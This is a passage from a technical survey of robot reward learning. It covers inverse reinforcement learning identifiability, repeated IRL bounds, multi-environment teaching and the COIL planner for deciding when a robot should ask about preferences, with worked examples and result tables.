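Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient, so Monday's push and Wednesday's comparison can go into the same product of likelihoods. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces are independent given the reward, meaning that one answer would not help someone who already knew the reward predict the next. A person who misjudges distances from one camera angle will misjudge them in every clip from that angle, so ten answers about those clips may give little more information about the reward than one.

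Suppose the answers are independent and the robot considers only two rewards, A and B, which it thinks equally likely. It asks questions on which A and B disagree, and the person answers in line with the true reward 70% of the time. If the first answer favours A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.70$$

Each further answer for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each answer for B divides them by the same number. Opposite answers cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead $k$, the number of answers for A minus the number for B:

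$$P(A) = \frac{(7/3)^k}{1 + (7/3)^k}$$

| Lead at which the robot stops | Belief in the leading reward | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 |

The last column requires one more calculation. If A is true, each answer raises the lead by one with probability 0.7 and lowers it by one with probability 0.3, an average gain of 0.4. A robot that stops when either reward is four ahead will finish at +4 about 96.7% of the time and at −4, the wrong reward, about 3.3% of the time, so the average final lead is 3.74. Dividing 3.74 by 0.4 gives an average of 9.3 answers.

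This is a fairly easy example because there are only two candidates and every question clearly distinguishes between them. When the desk robot asked about the detour, a person with the smaller penalty would also have chosen the detour 45% of the time, so the answer multiplied the odds of the larger penalty by only 1.6.

### Perfect behaviour that fits many rewards

Now suppose the person never makes a mistake, and carries the coffee along the detour. As before, the robot can infer that the extra penalty for each step above the laptop is more than 0.5. But penalties of 0.6 and 60 lead to the same behaviour on this desk, so the robot couldn't distinguish them even after watching the person take the same detour a hundred times.

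In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of this set as a key difficulty. The set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Their algorithms therefore need an extra principle to choose one reward. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the given policy beats every alternative by a clear margin, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later methods use maximum entropy instead. Either principle selects a reward, but the person's behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

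The problem has a simple geometry when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the list of a trajectory's feature totals and $w$ for the list of weights, so that $R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. If a perfectly reliable person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, then

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)\big) \ge 0$$

Every possible list of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The comparison cuts this space with a plane through the origin, and the robot can discard everything on one side. A second comparison helps only if its plane passes through the remaining region. Repeating the first question produces the same plane. A demonstration produces many planes, one for each alternative the person passed over, but this desk limits which planes are possible.

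Every plane passes through the origin, so error-free comparisons cannot distinguish $w$ from $2w$. This is usually harmless, since doubling every weight leaves the best route unchanged.

### A robot arm with 1,371 candidate rewards

A case study by Jeon and colleagues illustrates these cuts. A robot arm has to reach a goal while trading off efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the researchers spread 1,371 candidate lists of weights evenly over part of a sphere, where each point represents a different direction. They treated every piece of feedback as a hard constraint.

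The designer writes a reward function by hand, giving all three features equal weight. This function produces the right trajectories in two training environments, but so do many other reward functions, so the robot keeps all of them as candidates. In two test environments, the candidates produce different trajectories, and some bring the arm too close to the person while others bring it too close to the table. Engineers face this problem whenever they tune a reward by hand. A larger weight on efficiency may smooth the motion in one room but bring the arm too close to somebody in another.

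Next, the robot shows the person a trajectory that stays close to the table but is inefficient, and the person replaces it with a more direct one. This eliminates the candidates under which the robot would give up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, but the remaining ones still don't all produce the same trajectories. Finally, the person compares two trajectories and picks the one that prioritizes efficiency over distance from the table. The few candidates left all produce the correct trajectory in all four environments.

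The exact weights remain uncertain. The robot has resolved only the disagreements that affect these four environments, and a fifth might reveal another. The feedback also followed known weights without error, so the total of three pieces of feedback reflects a favourable case. The hand-written reward provided much of the information, because it summarised what the designer wanted in two environments at once.

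### What behaviour in one environment hides

In some respects, a noisy person reveals more than a perfect one, because the robot can see how often they choose each action. But these frequencies don't determine the reward. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, but it only records what they did and doesn't explain why they avoided the laptop.

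Suppose there are 100 situations with four actions in each. The action frequencies in each situation must add up to one, so behaviour gives the robot three independent numbers per situation, or 300 in total. Specifying a reward for every situation and action takes 400 numbers, so the robot is missing one per situation.

Those missing numbers correspond to a change called *potential shaping*. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each situation and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

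$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which we set to 1 for simplicity. If $h$ is 5 while the robot is holding the mug and 0 otherwise, the new reward adds 5 when the robot picks the mug up and subtracts 5 when it puts the mug down, so the two cancel over a whole delivery. In general, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $h$ at the end minus $h$ at the start. This difference is the same for every route between the same two points, so no choice among those routes can reveal whether the bonus was there.

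*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward each kind of feedback can't detect, even with infinite data. Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person don't determine potential shaping or the reward in situations the person can't reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous situations and actions. It shows that, for one fixed environment and one fixed way of starting, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in cases that never occur.

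Comparisons can determine more of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short clips that may start and end anywhere, and their answers follow the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$, the comparisons determine every reward except those of impossible events. Comparing a clip that ends with the mug in the gripper to one that ends with the mug on the desk would reveal the bonus of 5, provided people judge each clip only by the reward inside it.

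Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment if the bonus depends on what actually happens, but it can do harm if the robot has attached the bonus to an action. Suppose closing the gripper always worked during training, so the robot learned a reward of 5 for closing it near a mug. With a new, slippery gripper that often fails to hold the mug, the robot still gets 5 for each attempt, so the best policy under the learned reward may be to keep failing.

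Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which something similar happened to a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely when trained with a method that had absorbed the old dynamics into its learned score. A method that learned the potential separately produced a reward that still worked, and the robot learned to crawl.

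### Why a second environment helps

The desk robot has learned that the laptop penalty is above 0.5. On another desk, the straight route is the same but the detour takes 40 steps, for a total of −4. The straight route would also total −4 if the penalty were 1.5, so the detour is worth taking only if the penalty is higher. If the person goes straight over the laptop, the robot learns that the penalty is below 1.5. A third desk with a 35-step detour would test whether it is above or below 1. These three deliveries narrow the penalty's range more than a hundred deliveries on the first desk would.

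The same idea works without a hand-picked example. If the person follows the Boltzmann model in a way that allows for their own future noise, and $\beta$ is 1, their reward satisfies

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this leads to $s'$. The robot can observe both. $V(s)$ is how good it is to be in $s$. The robot doesn't know these values, which are the missing numbers, one for each situation. In a second environment, $\pi$, $p$ and $V$ all change but $r$ stays the same. Setting the two expressions for $r$ equal gives one equation for every combination of situation and action, which is usually enough to solve for $V$ in both environments.

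*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough in their dynamics or in how heavily the person discounts the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. With $n$ situations there are $2n$ unknown numbers, and the equations must place $2n - 1$ independent constraints on them, which leaves only the constant undetermined. Two nearly identical desks could fail this test, however many deliveries the robot watches on each.

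Economists often make the solution unique with an assumption instead of a second environment. They fix the reward of one action in every situation, for example by setting the value of walking away to zero. This is sometimes reasonable, as when someone stops reading a serialised novel and gets nothing further from it. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can fit all the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

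Ordinary use may provide some unplanned variety. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, it fitted a preference function to trips by many travellers, and one household is unlikely to give its robot nearly as much data.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

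*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalizes the need for variety. A person and an agent face a series of tasks. The reward in each task is $\theta_\star + R$, where $R$ is specific to the task and known to the agent, and $\theta_\star$ is what the person cares about in every task. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward successful parallel parking, and $\theta_\star$ might include courtesy to other drivers. A car that learned only from $R$ could park successfully but block in the cars next to it.

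In each task:

1. The agent sees the environment and $R$, and proposes a policy.
2. The person checks how much worse this policy is than the best one, judged by $\theta_\star + R$.
3. If the loss is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person accepts the policy and the agent learns nothing new.
4. If the loss is larger, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.

The agent aims to keep the total number of surprises low. The person only has to say whether a policy is good enough, not how large the loss is, but they have to check every proposal. Amin and colleagues say that a bad policy the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is easier to accept when the unnoticed problem is a slow delivery than when it is a danger.

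If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn $\theta_\star$ quickly by binary search. Suppose every situation offers two actions, staying put or moving to a reference situation whose reward is zero, and the unknown reward for each situation lies between −1 and 1. In the first task, the agent sets $R$ to zero. If the person stays in a given situation, its reward is at least zero. In the next task, the agent sets $R$ to −0.5 there. If the person now leaves, the reward is between 0 and 0.5. Each task halves the interval, so seven tasks are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01. The search runs in all situations at once, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in each one. The number of tasks needed to estimate the rewards to within $\varepsilon$ therefore grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of situations.

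In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) had already proved a similar result for an agent that can change only the environment. They also showed that when the agent must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

A household robot usually can't choose its tasks to run a binary search, so Amin and colleagues also consider the case where an adversary chooses them. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains every reward still considered possible, and acts as if the reward at its centre were the true one. A surprise means that the agent's policy was at least as good as the person's under the centre reward, but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward. The agent can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard the half that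 doesn't contain the true reward. It then fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half and repeats the process.

With $d$ unknown weights, each cut shrinks the volume by at least a factor of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. No cut ever removes a reward within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one, so the volume can't fall below a certain size. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per surprise gives the bound:

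$$\text{surprises} \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

For three weights and a tolerance of 0.1 on the paper's scale, the bound is about 100 surprises in total, however many tasks follow. It grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so with thirty weights there could in principle be thousands of surprises.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must expect a number of surprises at least proportional to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the proof, the adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets $R$ so that the two options look equally good given everything the agent knows. The agent then errs half the time, and each round of $d$ questions only halves its uncertainty about each weight. Real tasks don't come from an adversary, so the usual number should be lower, but the proof rules out any general method that learns many independent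 weights from one or two corrections.

These bounds assume that the person demonstrates a complete policy. If the person shows only a single trajectory, chance events can make good behaviour look bad. The demonstration should then start from the situation where the agent went wrong, since one from the beginning might never reach it. The agent also has to collect a batch of corrections before each cut, which adds a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to the bound.

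A robot needs experience in varied environments even when a person actively helps it learn. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes such help, still considers only one environment, so some ambiguity about the reward remains.

### Teaching across several environments

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examines which environments and kinds of feedback a teacher should choose. It proves that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. This happens whenever a second environment lets the features vary in a way the first does not. For example, if every route on a desk spends the same number of steps above the laptop, no feedback from that desk can reveal the laptop penalty. Across 200 small grids with random layouts, some narrowed the possible rewards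 to a thin wedge, while others left a large region.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. With unlimited error-free data, comparisons constrain the reward more than demonstrations, corrections or stops do, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. A demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats the others. But with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because each one supplies many constraints. Comparisons came close only at 15 to 20 pieces and had not overtaken demonstrations at 20, the largest number tested. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier, since they keep producing similar constraints.

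The proposed teaching method first lists every constraint that any feedback in the training environments could produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints. Once the chosen environments cover the whole list, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way. The experiments used two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each. Ten of the 50 were withheld from the teaching method and used for testing.

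With this method, the learner lost no reward on the unseen layouts of the first grid world and almost none in the second, where the agent had to avoid lava. With the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, the learner clearly lost reward in both. The greedy teacher needed 4 or 5 layouts with demonstrations in the first grid world, but 12 with stops in the lava world. When feedback in the lava world was chosen at random, though, stops worked better than comparisons. A stop tends to come just before the agent enters lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

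The teacher in these experiments knew the true reward and never made a mistake. The results therefore show how little feedback can be enough when it is well chosen. A robot that had to work out for itself what to ask would need more. The case for varied environments doesn't depend on having such a teacher, because it rests on a proof about what unlimited feedback can reveal.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

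In Amin and colleagues' setting, where the reward depends only on the situation, two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. No data about behaviour can reveal that constant, and no agent needs it, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. This assumes that the task never ends, or that the constant keeps accumulating afterwards. If the desk robot's score stops at delivery, adding 0.2 to every step turns the penalty for waiting into a bonus of 0.1, so the robot will take the longest route available.

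Other ambiguities remain even with infinite data of one kind, and they can change which action is best. Suppose a person always ranks a quick delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a spill. The robot can't determine from these rankings whether to take a quick route with a 10% risk of a spill. If a quick delivery is worth 1, a slow one 0 and a spill −1, the risky route averages 0.8 and is better than the slow one. If a spill is worth −100, the risky route averages −9.1 and is much worse. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles would determine the reward, up to the harmless changes of scale and potential.

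Noise can also show how much better one option is. If the person picks the detour over the straight route 73% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the gap between the two totals must be 1, so the laptop penalty is 1. A perfectly reliable person would pick the detour every time, which would show only that the penalty is above 0.5. However, this inference depends on the exact form of the noise. If $\beta$ were 2, the same 73% would imply a penalty of 0.75.

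When an action's outcome is uncertain, a person's choices can also fail to show how they value each outcome. Suppose a grip holds the mug nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for holding it and −9 for dropping it averages zero, the same as a reward of zero for either outcome, so the person's choices of action can't distinguish the two rewards. With a worse gripper that drops the mug half the time, the first reward averages −4 and the second is still zero. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward can depend on outcomes in this way, what the robot learned from behaviour in one environment guarantees nothing about actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

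None of this matters if the robot's task never changes. As Amin and colleagues point out, such a robot can copy one good demonstration and behave well without knowing the reward. A robot that sorts the same mugs into the same bins every day is close to this case. But the desk robot needs to know the reward itself as soon as somebody moves the laptop.

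## The view that a preference is a setting to ask about once

A robot that only has to put mugs in the right one of three bins doesn't need most of a reward function. It needs to know which bin the person wants, and the person can say. Vats and colleagues designed their planner, COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning), for cases like this. It treats a preference as a setting with a short list of possible values, asks the person to pick one, and uses the answer for every similar object. The harder part is deciding when to ask, because it is sometimes better to guess or to let the person put the mug away.

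### A preference as a hidden parameter

COIL adapts a model that *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) proposed for tasks that are similar but not identical. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to swing bats of different weights and lengths. The agent assumes that a few hidden numbers, such as the bat's length, account for all the differences, and it estimates only those instead of learning each new bat from scratch. The hidden numbers stay fixed for the whole task, which makes them much easier to infer than hidden facts that can change while the agent is acting. Once the agent knows them, it faces an ordinary planning problem.

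In the 2013 model, the hidden parameters determine how the world responds to an action, and every task has the same reward. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) lets them determine the reward too. In COIL they determine only the reward, so the hidden part of each task is what the user wants. The reward has a safety term and a preference term. The safety term is the same for every user and penalises things like dropping an object, while the preference term depends on the setting. Vats and colleagues say that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning could also handle their problem, but that the hidden-parameter model makes it tractable.

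The robot learns the setting by making a *preference request*, in which the person picks from all the available options. This is more efficient than comparing options two at a time. Each comparison eliminates at most one option, so even a perfectly reliable person needs three comparisons to identify their favourite of four bins, but only one preference request.

In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the choice set of a preference request contains every possible preference, and the person never errs. COIL gives the chosen setting a likelihood of one and every other setting a likelihood of zero, so one answer takes the robot from complete uncertainty to certainty. Bayes' rule works here as it does for a nudge or a demonstration. One interaction is enough because the list of settings is short and complete and the robot treats the answer as correct. A person who misspeaks would therefore mislead the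 robot about every later mug.

### Separating the lesson from the preference

A demonstration conveys the task and the preference together, but COIL has a separate query for each. The robot asks for a demonstration when it lacks a skill, and for a preference when it doesn't know the setting. A robot that can already move mugs can therefore ask about the bin without needing another demonstration of the whole movement.

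Whether a robot can learn a skill independently of a person's preference depends on the task. In COIL's simplest test, a grid where the robot carries objects to one of three places, a skill learned for one destination also works for the others. In the tests with simulated and real arms, Vats and colleagues assume that a skill works only with the setting the person taught. A robot that has learned to grasp a mug by the rim needs another lesson to grasp it by the handle, so it should ask about the grasp before the first lesson. If it gets the setting wrong, correcting the mistake may take a second demonstration as well as a second question.

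### Planning who does what

For each object, the robot can do the task with a skill it has, ask for a lesson, ask the person to do the task, or ask for their preference. Vats and colleagues give every action and every failure a cost on a single scale. The main simulations use these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The robot does the task | 10 |
| The person states a preference | 20 |
| The person does the task | 80 |
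| The person teaches a skill | 50, 100 or 200 |
| The robot fails to carry out the skill | 100 |
| The robot succeeds, but not in the way the person wanted | 100 |

The three teaching costs stand for an experienced teacher, an average one and a novice.

Suppose four mugs and one lemon will arrive, the robot has no skills, and a lesson costs 100. For the mugs, a lesson, a preference request and four executions cost 100 + 20 + 40 = 160, while having the person put all four away would cost 320. For the lemon, learning would cost 130, while having the person put it away would cost 80. The best plan is to learn about mugs and leave the lemon to the person, for a total cost of 240. With these costs, learning is the better choice if an object appears at least twice. If a lesson costs 200, the object has to appear at least four times.

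With dozens of objects, and skills that each cover several of them, there are too many possible plans to check one by one. Vats and colleagues therefore convert the problem into *facility location*, a standard problem in operations research. A company wants to serve all its customers as cheaply as possible. Each warehouse costs something to open, and each customer costs something to serve from the cheapest open warehouse. The company has to choose the set of warehouses $F'$ that minimises

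$$\sum_{i \in F'} f_i + \sum_{j} \min_{i \in F'} c_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the cost of opening warehouse $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of serving customer $j$ from it.

In COIL, the customers are tasks and the warehouses are interactions. Asking the person to put away the lemon is a warehouse that costs 80 to open and serves one customer for free. A lesson on mugs costs 100 to open and can serve this mug and every later one, but no earlier ones. A skill the robot already has costs nothing to open. The cost of serving a task with a skill includes the expected penalties:

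$$c = 10 + 100\,(1 - \lambda\rho) + 100\,(1 - b(\theta))$$

Here $\lambda$ is the estimated probability that a lesson will succeed, $\rho$ is the probability that the skill will work on this object, and $b(\theta)$ is the robot's belief that the person wants setting $\theta$.

No known algorithm solves every large facility location problem exactly in a reasonable time, but good approximations exist. COIL repeatedly opens whichever warehouse has the lowest cost per customer served. If the service costs behave like distances, the resulting plan costs at most three times as much as the best one. In Vats and colleagues' tests, the plans were close to the best. The robot makes a new plan after every interaction. If a lesson on mugs fails, the robot lowers $\lambda$ for mugs and may then leave them to the person.

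### When a question pays for itself

The planner first works out the cheapest plan without a question, at cost $J$. It then imagines each possible answer $\theta$ in turn, updates its beliefs as if it had heard that answer, and plans again, at cost $J(\theta)$. It asks if

$$c_{\text{pref}} + \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,J(\theta) \le J$$

where $c_{\text{pref}}$ is the cost of asking.

Suppose a robot that can already move mugs has one mug to put away, and three bins are equally likely to be the right one. A guess is wrong two times in three, so its expected penalty is about 67, which brings the plan's expected total to 77. If the robot asks, the total is 20 + 10 = 30. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the bin it thinks most likely, guessing has an expected penalty of $100(1-p)$. For a single task that the robot is going to do anyway, asking is better when $p$ is below 80%.

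If five mugs are coming and all belong in the same bin, an uncorrected wrong guess carries a penalty of 500 instead of 100, and asking is worthwhile up to a confidence of 96%. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in software agents that book travel and shop online. In its benchmark, some preferences are worth asking about only because they will matter in more than one task. A rule that weighs each question against the current task alone acquired 5% of these preferences, while a method that counts future uses acquired 80%.

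If the person will do the task whatever the answer is, asking is never worthwhile. They already know where they want the lemon, so asking would add a cost of 20 and change nothing. But an answer can change who should do the task. Suppose two lemons are coming and the robot can't handle lemons yet. Learning the skill and then guessing the bin would cost about 253, so the best plan without asking is to leave both to the person, at a cost of 160. If the robot asks, it can learn the skill and put both in the right bin for 20 + 100 + 20 = 140. It should therefore ask, even though it would handle neither lemon without the answer.

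The test evaluates each question separately. If a task had two unknown settings and the robot's help were worthwhile only after it learned both, the test could reject each question even when asking both would be worth it.

This way of valuing a question is much older than COIL. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply it to a robot that diagnoses its own failures, and trace it to Howard's work on the value of information. When they allow for wrong and unhelpful answers, their robot should stop asking once it is 59% confident, rather than 70%.

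### Results in the grid world

Vats and colleagues tested COIL against three other planners:

- C-ADL plans lessons and divides up the work much as COIL does, but requests a preference whenever its confidence is below 80%.
- IG picks the action with the largest gain in information or skill after subtracting a scaled cost.
- CBA asks about anything it is unsure of, whether a skill or a preference.

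C-ADL's threshold is exactly the break-even point for a single task that the robot will do itself, so the comparison with COIL mainly tests whether it helps to consider who will do the task.

The grid world had 30 random sequences of 15 objects, drawn from nine varieties. With a teaching cost of 100, the averages were:

| Planner | Lessons | Tasks left to the person | Preference requests | Total cost |
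|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 4.13 | 2.77 | 4.13 | 839.67 |
| C-ADL | 4.17 | 2.70 | 6.87 | 893.0 |
| IG and CBA | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 | 974.0 |

COIL's cost is about 53 (6%) lower than C-ADL's. The two planners requested almost the same number of lessons and left almost the same number of tasks to the person, so nearly all of the difference comes from COIL making 2.74 fewer preference requests, each of which adds 20 to the cost. C-ADL requested preferences about where to put objects that it then left to the person. IG and CBA also requested lessons on objects that appeared only once.

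When a lesson cost 50, all four planners had the same average cost, 630.67, because for an object that appears once, a lesson, a question and an execution cost 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, the same as having the person do the task. When a lesson cost 200, COIL averaged 1,158 and C-ADL 1,199.67, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both are close to the 1,200 it would cost for the person to do all fifteen tasks. With a novice teacher, then, the robot brought little benefit under any of the planners, and COIL mostly avoided making things worse by leaving 13.2 of the 15 tasks to the person.

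All four planners assume that the answer to a single preference request applies to every similar object, and none of them infers a reward from repeated comparisons or corrections. The results are therefore good evidence that a robot should consider future tasks before asking, but they don't test whether a robot learns more from one request than from many pieces of implicit feedback. Testing that would require a comparison with a method that learned the same people's preferences from nudges or demonstrations.

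### Results on robot arms

A simulated arm sorted 30 objects of seven types into four bins. It couldn't learn to handle the mugs, which were too wide for its gripper. With a teaching cost of 100, COIL's total cost averaged 1,722 and C-ADL's 1,990. Preferences explain little of this gap, since COIL made 5.6 preference requests and C-ADL made 6.4, which accounts for only 16. A version of COIL that didn't learn from failed lessons had a cost of 1,940, so most of the benefit came from giving up on the mugs. The averages are rough because there were only ten sequences and costs varied widely between them.

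In the same experiment, IG wasted its questions when a lesson cost 200. It left all 30 tasks to the person but still made 6.4 preference requests per sequence. Its cost was 2,528, which is 128 more than if the robot had asked no questions and done no tasks.

(The paper's introduction gives savings of 12% to 20% in the manipulation simulations, and a table caption gives 7% to 18%. The averages in the table imply savings of 11% to 17% over the best of the rival planners.)

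In the physical conveyor-belt test, each of the five sequences had 20 objects drawn from 12 kinds, one of which was five times as likely to appear as any other. Some objects, such as mugs and bottles, could be grasped in two ways. A lesson had a cost of 100, and having the person sort an object had a cost of 50. In the four sequences without a teaching failure, COIL's average cost was 870, 19% lower than C-ADL's 1,075. COIL made 1.5 preference requests on average, and C-ADL made 14. Since there were only 12 kinds, C-ADL must have asked about some of them more than once, perhaps to ask about the grasp and the bin separately.

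COIL's robot learned one skill per sequence on average and sorted about six objects. Even so, COIL reduced the cost of the collaboration below 1,000, the cost of having the person sort everything, while C-ADL raised it above that.

In the fifth sequence, the robot failed to learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface confused its camera. COIL asked for one lesson and one preference, then left the other 19 objects to the person, for a total burden of 1,280. C-ADL asked for six lessons and 16 preferences, for a total burden of 2,320. Replanning clearly limited the burden, although the person would still have been better off without the robot. This is one of only a few sequences, so the conveyor experiment is best seen as a demonstration that the method works on real hardware.

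### What a question costs a real person

These results depend on the costs, which Vats and colleagues chose. The users in the simulations were programs, and a pretrained policy gave the demonstrations on the conveyor. The planner's advantage over C-ADL in the grid world would halve if a question cost 10 instead of 20 and both planners behaved as before.

Vats and colleagues assume that demonstrations are more of a burden than preference queries, citing *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons. In that study, 144 people gave several kinds of feedback, half of them on a simulated lunar lander and half on image captions. On the lander, people took longer to compare two videos than to fly a demonstration, and they were less confident in their comparisons, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are more of a burden than comparisons. It gives more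 support to the assumption for COIL's own kind of question, because picking a bin is closer to labelling, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the easiest kinds of feedback. Guiding a robot arm is also probably harder than flying the lander with four keys. COIL's ranking of these burdens is plausible, but the study doesn't supply the ratio between them, which the planner needs.

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested direct questions with 18 people who wore smart glasses while they put away household objects. In one round, the participants decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, the robot asked up to three questions per object, such as whose cup this was, either during the tidying or afterwards. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at an average of 4.67 when they decided what to tell it, 2.72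 when it asked during the task, and 2.87 when it asked afterwards. They found the questions easy to answer, and some gave information they wouldn't have thought to volunteer.

This supports COIL's assumption that people can state such preferences when asked, at least for the young, mostly student participants in this study. It also suggests that the burden of answering a question isn't fixed. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, when the object was in their hands, but five preferred to answer afterwards, and there was weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds. The robot didn't act on the answers, so the study can't show how often a single answer would lead to the right behaviour.

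### What "once" assumes

COIL asks once per kind of object, and the designer decides what counts as a kind. In the grid world, objects of the same kind share a type and a colour, while for the simulated arm they only need to share a type. On the conveyor, an answer about one object also changes the robot's beliefs about others in the same broad category, such as kitchen items or toys. Broader kinds mean fewer questions but more exceptions. Someone may want every mug in the kitchen bin except the one they keep pens in. Since the robot is certain after one answer, it won't ask about the exception, and each misplaced object carries a penalty of 100. With the penalties COIL uses, applying the answer to another object is better than asking again only if there is at least an 80% chance that the same setting applies.

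The planner also needs to know the list of tasks in advance. A robot that expects only one mug will leave it to the person, and if three more arrive, it has missed the chance to learn on the first. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable list will often be unavailable, and that COIL assumes preferences are discrete and never change, while real preferences take many forms and can shift.

The choice of bin is discrete, but the desk robot's route past the laptop can vary continuously. Hwang and colleagues' five features, with three possible weights each, already allow more than 240 preferences, too many to show as one list. The robot could ask five questions with three options each, so "once" would mean once per feature. The person would have to know what "keep away from the laptop" implies when it conflicts with "keep away from my face", because their answers give the robot only coarse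 weights for trading one against the other. A designer could add finer options, such as 10, 20 or 30 centimetres from the laptop, but the person may not know which they want until they see how much longer the coffee takes. If the option they want isn't on the list, they will have to pick the closest one, and the robot will treat that wrong setting as certain.

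## Asking a few questions and remembering the answers

COIL has to ask which bin a new person wants because it starts with no information about their preferences. But a robot could use data from earlier households to predict what a new owner wants. If 85% of those households kept their mugs in the kitchen bin, a robot with a single mug to put away could reasonably guess instead of asking.

Several methods build on this and fall between the two views. Like COIL, they ask direct questions, but only a few. They infer the person's other preferences from data on other people, and they store the answers so the person doesn't have to repeat them. Most of this research concerns conversational assistants rather than robot arms, and many of the preferences are about how the assistant explains things.

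### Starting from what other people want

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a method for an assistant that has no record of its user. The user brings a problem, such as a medical question, and the assistant has to find out how this user wants the answer explained. CAPE uses 15 criteria per problem, such as humour, formal definitions and real-world examples. The user can rate each one from 1 (avoid) to 5 (want), or have no preference. A typical user cares about only two to four criteria, so most questions picked at random will miss them.

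Before it meets the user, CAPE learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. Then, for each new user:

1. It starts with a belief that matches the population.
2. It picks one criterion and asks the user to rate it.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which also changes its predictions for criteria it hasn't asked about.
4. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

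The third step is easiest to follow in a version that sorts people into a few types. If $z$ is the type, $a_i$ the criterion in question $i$ and $v_i$ the user's answer, then

$$P(z \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(z)\prod_i P(v_i \mid a_i, z)$$

Suppose the desk robot has data on earlier owners, half of them cautious and half hurried. Among the cautious owners, 90% would wait longer for a safer route, compared with 20% of the hurried ones. The robot asks its new owner this question, and the owner says no. The probability that this owner is the hurried type rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, and the robot's other beliefs shift too:

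| Preference | Cautious owners | Hurried owners | Belief before | After "no" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mug away from my face | 80% | 30% | 55% | 36% | 71% |
| Hold the mug by the handle | 70% | 20% | 45% | 26% | 61% |
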